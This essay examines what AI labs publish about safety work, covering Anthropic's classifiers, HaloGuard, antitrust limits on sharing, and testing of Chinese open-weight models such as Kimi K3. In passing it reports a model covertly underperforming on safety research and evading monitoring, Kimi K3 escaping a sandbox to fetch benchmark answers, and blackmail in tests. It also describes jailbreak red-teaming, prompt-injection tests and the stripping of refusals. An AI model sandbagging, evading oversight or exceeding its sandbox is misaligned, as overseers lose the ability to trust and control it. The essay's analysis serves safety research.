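Outsiders cannot see most unpublished safety work, but Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are partly public, so it is possible to tell what the company chose to publish and what it withheld. The classifiers stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even when a user has found a way around Claude's own refusals.

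*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the researchers built their classifiers. They wrote a constitution listing which subjects are allowed, such as high-school chemistry, and which are not, such as buying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote large numbers of harmless and harmful examples for each rule, and other software translated and reworded them to add variety. The researchers trained one classifier on these examples to check what users send and another to check Claude's answer as it appears, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

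To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a subject. They spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one, but that version refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone, but needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

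A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs much less computing. Like OpenAI's internal filters, it works in two stages, but the first stage checks Claude's activations and the second checks the question and answer together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing and a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05%. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

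Anthropic published the constitutions, the training method, the test results and a general account of which attacks had beaten the first system. It did not release the trained classifiers or their training data. Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote that they left out some details "to preserve system security".

#### Why keep the classifiers?

The security reason for withholding the classifiers is plausible. Anyone who had them could practise evading them in private, as critics said of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and a single success against Anthropic's classifiers could help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic made its main classifiers by fine-tuning Claude models, so publishing them would also have meant publishing the weights of a small Claude model. The company would probably have kept them closed even without the security risk.

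The work Anthropic did publish is harder to explain as commercial self-interest. For a lab that spends $1 billion a year running its models, cutting the cost of this protection from 23.7% to 1% saves about $227 million a year. A company that wanted to be the only one able to afford good safeguards would have kept the method secret. Anthropic might have published it to attract recruits or because it feared an accident at another lab.

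Outsiders have since rebuilt part of the system. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the American company Astroware AI and an Indian university, describes itself as the first open-weight version of the approach. Its developers started from Alibaba's small Qwen models, wrote a constitution with 46 policies, and generated about 1.26 million examples. For each harmful subject, they included a harmless request with similar wording so that the classifier would learn to judge intent rather than react to alarming words.

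The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored better on average than every other open classifier in the comparison, including some over thirty times its size. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests. That rate would produce 43,000 mistakes in a million harmless messages, compared with 500 at Anthropic's rate. The real gap is probably smaller, because HaloGuard's tests contain many deliberately difficult requests and Anthropic measured ordinary traffic. HaloGuard also covers a wider range of subjects and checks what users send but not the model's answers.

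This version took 18 months to appear, which suggests that the paper contained enough for a small team to copy the idea but not the finished product. A competitor with its own capable model would have had an easier job.

### Reasons to stay silent

Labs probably leave most of this work unpublished because writing it up takes too much effort. An engineer who makes a filter slightly more accurate has improved safety, but writing up the change could take weeks and might not impress anyone. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes that labs publish more short, informal notes, which should work if effort is the real obstacle.

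The best reason to withhold a method that defeats a released model's safeguards is that people could misuse it. This reason also applies, less clearly, to safety research that makes models more capable, such as training on human feedback. A stranger worry is that models learn from text on the web, and if much of it describes AI systems deceiving people, future models may learn to predict that they will do the same. They may also learn to recognise tests for deception.

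The benefit to rivals matters most when a safety method also improves the product. A reliable way to stop a model cheating on programming tasks, for example, would make the model more trustworthy and give customers better software. The economics of complements predicts that a lab would be reluctant to publish such a method.

One reader of the LessWrong post argued that this applies only to everyday safety. A company choosing between two AI suppliers bears a tiny share of the risk of a global catastrophe, so it won't pay much more for a supplier that adds less to it. Labs should therefore lose little by sharing research on preventing catastrophes. The author replied that the two kinds of safety overlap, since a model that secretly diverts computing power would worry both a safety researcher and the customer paying for that power. The reader's distinction fits what French-Owen and Gao described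 at OpenAI, but the effort of publishing explains that pattern about as well.

Labs may hide solutions as well as problems to avoid embarrassment. A lab that finds an effective safeguard but considers it too expensive to use may prefer not to reveal that it isn't using it. Publishing a problem can also make the most open company look like the worst one. Another reader complained that newspapers had vilified Claude after Anthropic reported that the model would blackmail people in tests, though other companies' models had done the same.

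Legal risk gives labs reasons both to withhold safety findings and to publish them. A lawyer may object to publishing an early, uncertain finding because someone who later sues the company could quote it. But hiding a known defect can cost far more. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and airbags, and took about ten years to recall the cars. Compensating victims in 399 claims, including 124 deaths, cost the company $625 million, and it forfeited another $900 million to the government.

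### Bad news that labs did publish

Labs sometimes publish findings that they would be expected to keep secret out of embarrassment and legal caution. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as making models more capable. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this, and the company couldn't identify the exact cause.

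The former policy researcher said that papers like this one, which report a problem without a solution, were the hardest to get approved. The paper concerned a recent flagship model and gave customers a reason to wonder whether the model would hold back on their work too. OpenAI could expect other labs to look for the same fault, which would make everyone safer, but it had little to gain in sales from publishing.

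Anthropic risked less with its May 2026 disclosure. It wrote that its Claude 4 models had shown several kinds of misbehaviour during training and that "it was clear we needed to improve our safety training". By then it had newer models and remedies to describe, and it had published the blackmail results the year before.

These papers show that labs can publish unfavorable findings, but not how many they withhold. One published failure could be the only one a lab found or one of ten. Better evidence would come from cases where outsiders discover a fault and the lab's records show whether it already knew.

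Some published findings also lack the detail others need to use them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that researchers at AI companies study one another's papers and risk reports to learn about problems such as monitoring, but rarely find enough practical detail. Cotra, who works at the testing organisation METR, would like companies to explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them. METR tried to set an example with its August 2026 report on the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. METR explained its methods in the report but withheld its prompts and code.

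### Crash data as a trade secret

Companies may keep safety information private when customers and regulators care a great deal about safety. Driverless-car companies, for example, rarely share records of crashes or near-crashes, even though one company's record could help every other company avoid the same accident.

For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees who worked with crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies a competitive edge, and one called the data "the new gold". Crash records are expensive to prepare, and the way a company labels and stores them can reveal how its driving software works. Even sharing them between teams in the same company caused political trouble.

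Laws that require companies to report accidents haven't solved this. They often require only general facts, such as the month of a crash, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt, and companies share little more. The new American laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents could have the same weakness if officials accept a few lines of description.

Twelve interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are, and AI labs publish more than car companies do. But the comparison supports a prediction from the economics of sharing, that companies will share safety methods less once customers start choosing products on safety. A driverless-car company can't put its cars on the road until it has shown some evidence that they are safe, so being safer gets it to market sooner. AI labs haven't faced that requirement, which may be part of the reason they have shared so much.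 A law that made safety tests compulsory before release could therefore improve safety but also make labs more secretive about how they passed.

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest ways to separate useful information from trade secrets. Companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing how their own cars handle them. Universities could act as intermediaries, and governments could help pay to prepare the data. Petri's public scenarios already work somewhat like the shared simulator for language models, since a lab can contribute a situation its model failed to handle without releasing the model.

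### Sharing with competitors only

Some safety information is useful to other labs but too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit founded in July 2023, gives labs a way to exchange it privately. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026).

All the members signed an agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

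- weaknesses in models, such as methods of getting round safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons or cyberattacks and a model's ability to act on its own

Sharing is voluntary. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether one member supplied nearly everything or whether anyone changed a model as a result.

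Cotra is more pessimistic, writing that it is socially and legally very hard for competitors to share detailed information in private and that attempts have run into difficulty. The two accounts may describe different kinds of sharing. Warning a competitor about a new jailbreak reveals little about how a lab builds its products, while explaining how to train a model to behave well reveals much more and isn't listed in the Forum's agreement.

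Private exchange deals with misuse much better than with competition. It also leaves out university researchers and developers that don't belong to the Forum, including Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. A lab that feared an accident at a careless competitor would want those developers included.

The Forum would also be a good place to test Anthropic's reasons for withholding its classifiers. Sharing the training data with the other members would help competitors a lot but attackers little. If Anthropic refused, that would suggest that secrecy also protects a commercial advantage, unless the company had good reason to fear a leak.

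### Could sharing be illegal?

Antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that harm competition, such as fixing prices or jointly limiting what they sell. A promise by leading labs to delay their next models could look like a joint limit on sales, even if they made it for safety reasons. The Forum worked out the scope of its exchanges with its members' lawyers and kept it narrow.

The risk became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said that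 safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems a sensible compromise, because an exemption broad enough to cover every useful conversation could also protect a harmful one. Regulators could say, for example, that labs may exchange jailbreaks but not release dates. Such guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits, though it might make weak ones easier to defend against.

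Publishing a method should generally carry less antitrust risk than sharing it among a few competitors. A lab that posts its code online makes no agreement with anyone, and small companies and customers get the code at the same time as large rivals. A private group of the biggest labs looks more suspicious, especially if it leaves out smaller ones. But what a lab communicates probably matters more than whether it does so publicly or privately, and publishing can create other problems.

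| What a lab could communicate | If it publishes | If it tells only competitors |
|---|---|---|
| A finished safety method | Little antitrust risk | Some risk, mainly if the group excludes smaller companies |
| A way round a model's safeguards | Little antitrust risk, but attackers can use it | Fairly little risk if the exchange stays narrow |
| A fault in its own model | Little antitrust risk, but injured customers could cite it | Less publicity, but a court could still demand the records |
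| Willingness to delay a model if others do | Plaintiffs may call it an invitation to agree | The greatest risk |

Antitrust law therefore gives labs a good reason to be careful about coordinating a pause, and a reasonable one to limit what they say to each other in private. It is a poor reason to keep a harmless safety method secret, because a lab can publish the method without asking competitors to do anything.

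## Kimi K3 and other open-weight models: are released safety methods taken up?

Unlike Anthropic, several Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models. By most accounts, they also publish much less about safety than Anthropic does. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, so it matters whether these developers use the safety methods that other labs have released.

### A model close to the frontier

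Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open. It divides most of them among 896 "experts" and uses only 16 at a time, which reduces the computation needed for each answer. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips, so most users will need a hosting company.

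Moonshot AI ranked Kimi K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but ahead of the other models it tested, in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). The model came fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

Accounts differ on how cheap Kimi K3 was. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A job with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $0.45, compared with $1.20 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Axios described Kimi K3 as costing a fraction of what American models did. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares it with models on sale at the time and concludes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price its model as a discount substitute. Moonshot seems to have thought Kimi K3 was good enough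 to sell at close to the normal price, yet it gave away the weights.

### Why give it away?

Chinese developers started from behind. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes two shocks in late 2022: the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Open-weight models quickly became central to the Chinese response. Chen's article on the release of the earlier Kimi K2, *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, linked the industry's move towards openness to efficiency and wider adoption. Moonshot gives similar reasons for releasing Kimi K3's weights, and adds that it wants to promote research.

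Moonshot also sells products alongside the free model, including a hosted service, a business package and a programming tool called Kimi Code. It warns that Kimi K3's answers may become unstable if other software doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and recommends Kimi Code as a compatible option. The free weights can therefore bring customers to Moonshot's own tools.

Moonshot limited what it gave away with Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the company sold access for 11 days before its planned release date for the weights and attached a restrictive licence. NVIDIA lists the size and sources of the model's training data as undisclosed.

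If developers release weights because they are behind, Chinese developers should become less open as they catch up. Alibaba partly fits this pattern. In September 2025 it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, but continued to release those of smaller models. Moonshot doesn't fit so far, because it promised to release the weights of its next, stronger model too. One likely reason is that an American or German company may not trust a service in Beijing with its files, but can run downloaded weights on its own machines. A Chinese developer that withheld the weights of its best model could lose those customers even if the model were better than any competitor's.

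### What the developers publish about safety

Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 has no section on safety tests, but the company warns there that the model can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. Moonshot tells customers who need firm limits to write them into the model's instructions. The warning proved accurate in August, when Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

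#### Trimming a model's hacking skills

Moonshot published much more about safety when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The company had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to do so. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in two later stages of training. The company removed that material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

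Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
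| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal took away less than a fifth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's gain over Kimi K3, but it moved the new model from above DeepSeek's model to below it. This matters under the marginal-risk standard that OpenAI used for gpt-oss because, by Moonshot's figures, attackers could already download a slightly better model.

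Moonshot's stated rule is looser than that. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it counts closed models as part of that frontier. As with gpt-oss and o3, comparing open weights with closed models understates the danger that a release adds, because a company can cut criminals off from a closed model but not from weights it has released.

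Moonshot may have had reasons other than safety for the removal. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, so the company also had reason to avoid a hacking scandal in the United States. Still, Moonshot published a comparison that few developers have offered, including the unflattering result that the removal achieved only a modest reduction.

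#### DeepSeek, Alibaba and the rest

In its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with an older version of GPT-4o. It rated safety as much better when a separate filter on its service checked the conversation. DeepSeek had also adapted Anthropic's Constitutional AI for training, though mainly to improve its models' answers.

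Alibaba has gone further and released a classifier of its own. Qwen3Guard, also from September 2025, comes in three sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, and covers 119 languages and dialects. It labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, so each company can decide whether to block controversial material. One version checks a model's answer as the model writes it. Qwen3Guard does much the same job as Meta's Llama Guard, which suggests that the idea spread even though Alibaba built its own tool.

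Chinese developers have been slower to copy the more expensive tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting anything comparable to OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning tests.

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results at or before launch.

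The count probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. It treats a small experimental model the same as a flagship and includes years when hardly anyone published such tests. Companies may also have tested models without saying so. But customers can't use unpublished results, and nine results published at launch in almost six years is very few.

This is partly because Chinese developers answer more to their government than to the public. According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 rules on generative AI deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected behaviour. A government-backed framework from September 2025 covers weapons and loss of human control, but only as guidance. CAICT, a state research institute, has run safety tests since 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part,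 according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer could therefore do a fair amount of safety work that foreigners never see.

### What outside testers found

Open weights let outsiders do some of the testing that a developer skips. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, without needing permission from the developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). By contrast, Anthropic could decline to give the British institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

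#### Kimi K3 as a hacker

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together and published their first results on 23 July, before the weights were due to be released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

The first gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

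The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable closed models.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, badly protected systems. The testers also switched off the service-level safeguards on the American models, which ordinary users can't do. They didn't have to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal might therefore get more use out of Kimi K3 than out of a stronger model that refuses.

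Kimi K3.1 Pro exploited far more flaws than Kimi K3 in Moonshot's own test, so the July results are weak evidence of how dangerous the newer model is.

#### GLM-5.2's safeguards

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) looks more closely at safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked for a working exploit without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

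The result for businesses was better. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of 31 public attacks made GLM-5.2 follow the instructions. When software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open models but not as long as closed American models.

Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, safeguards or hidden instructions for this model. Under its old name, it was one of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework.

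#### Borrowed tests

Independent researchers have also applied the American labs' published methods to Chinese models. One group used Petri on Kimi K2.5. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, adapted an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or plans to shut it down. It measured how often models recognised that this was a test. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to MEXC, which cites the South China Morning Post. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better behaviour.

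This counts as take-up of Anthropic's method, but by researchers and not by the companies that decide whether to release a model.

Some open-weight developers test their models' safety thoroughly and publish the results as well as the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes testing each of six open models on 88 safety tasks, with more than 16,000 scored answers per model. It also tests Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model on the same tasks for comparison. A further 311 tasks test how the largest model behaves when it can use a browser, files and other tools.

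### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices, covers nine companies in its summer edition. These include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but not Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI each got an F, as eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports.

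Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, relying mostly on public documents and the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the four companies that didn't answer the survey: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The three companies that got an F are all among them. Companies that do little about safety may have less reason to reply, but a company that did good safety work without disclosing it would also score badly.

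The index also rewards practices that Western labs invented, such as published safety frameworks. That helps Anthropic, which wrote one of the first. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires. eWEEK notes that the scores don't certify how safely any model behaves.

University researchers led by a team at Stanford compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about data, computing, safety and other topics. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI scored 35 out of 100, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. The gap between OpenAI and the other two is much smaller than in the safety index, and the low scores show that companies can publish their weights and still withhold most other information.

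### How much depends on take-up?

It is hard to measure how many American businesses use Chinese models, because companies don't have to disclose which models they download. CAISI concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. But Lambert found that Chinese models attract fewer users than comparable Western ones.

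Safety methods can do a lot for a business such as Airbnb, because it wants its chatbot to behave well and can install a classifier around it. A company that uses Kimi K3 could add Qwen3Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard without Moonshot's help. For these users, whether the business or its hosting company has adopted a method matters more than whether Moonshot has. Criminals would not add a classifier, so only safeguards inside the weights can help against them.

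### Three obstacles

#### The service's safeguards stay behind

A model's released weights don't include the filters and monitoring that its hosted service uses. DeepSeek found that R1 was only moderately safe without the filter on DeepSeek's service. CAISI cautions that its results for GLM-5.2 might differ from those on Z.ai's own service.

#### Fine-tuning removes what is left

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises research on how easily people can remove a model's refusals. One team removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Another needed only about a hundred examples. A third removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's fine-tuning service, but the developer of a closed model can withdraw the altered version.

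Most people don't need to remove a model's refusals themselves. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Some makers of these models use abliteration, which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and deletes it.

Safety results for an original model may also not apply to a version that someone has adapted without harmful intent. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for anyone who adapts a model, which includes retesting its safety and reporting how it compares with the original.

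#### One company pays and everyone benefits

Suppose a lasting safeguard would cost an open-weight developer $5 million and prevent $50 million of harm. If 1% of that harm would have fallen on the developer, the safeguard would save it only $500,000. The developer would lose $4.5 million, even though the world as a whole would be $45 million better off. For Z.ai, $5 million would have been almost 5% of its 2025 revenue of $105 million. The developer also earns little or nothing from copies that run on other companies' machines, and customers can switch to a rival's model if the safeguard makes the developer's model less useful.

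*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the science of managing these risks a collective good that needs collective effort, and says developers may currently have little incentive to be open about it. Free methods from richer labs reduce what other developers spend on inventing safeguards, but those developers must still pay to use them.

### Safeguards that last after release

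Researchers are therefore looking for safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tamper resistance as a key goal and names careful selection of training data as one way to achieve it. If dangerous material is left out of training, the model has no knowledge of it for an attacker to recover.

The evidence that filtering training data makes open-weight models safer is mixed. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such material, and the filtering did not visibly harm their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.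 OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had much less effect, and after Moonshot removed security data, its model could still exploit four in five flaws.

Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as released. An attacker could retrain it on public security material and might quickly recover the 9.5 points it lost. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on other techniques, such as erasing selected knowledge from a finished model, though they note that critics have faulted these for weakening useful abilities or being easy to get around.

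The modular training method from AE Studio and Anthropic could make lasting safeguards cheaper for developers like Moonshot and Meta, which sell access to models and also give weights away. A company that uses filtering has to train twice to get a full model for trusted customers and a safer one for the public, but with removable modules it trains only once.

The method should work better for some dangers than for others. Few customers need a model with advanced virology knowledge, so a developer can remove that module and lose little. Hacking is harder to separate because Moonshot's model acquired much of that skill through training on programming. A module containing all of the model's hacking ability would probably also contain much of what programmers want from the model.
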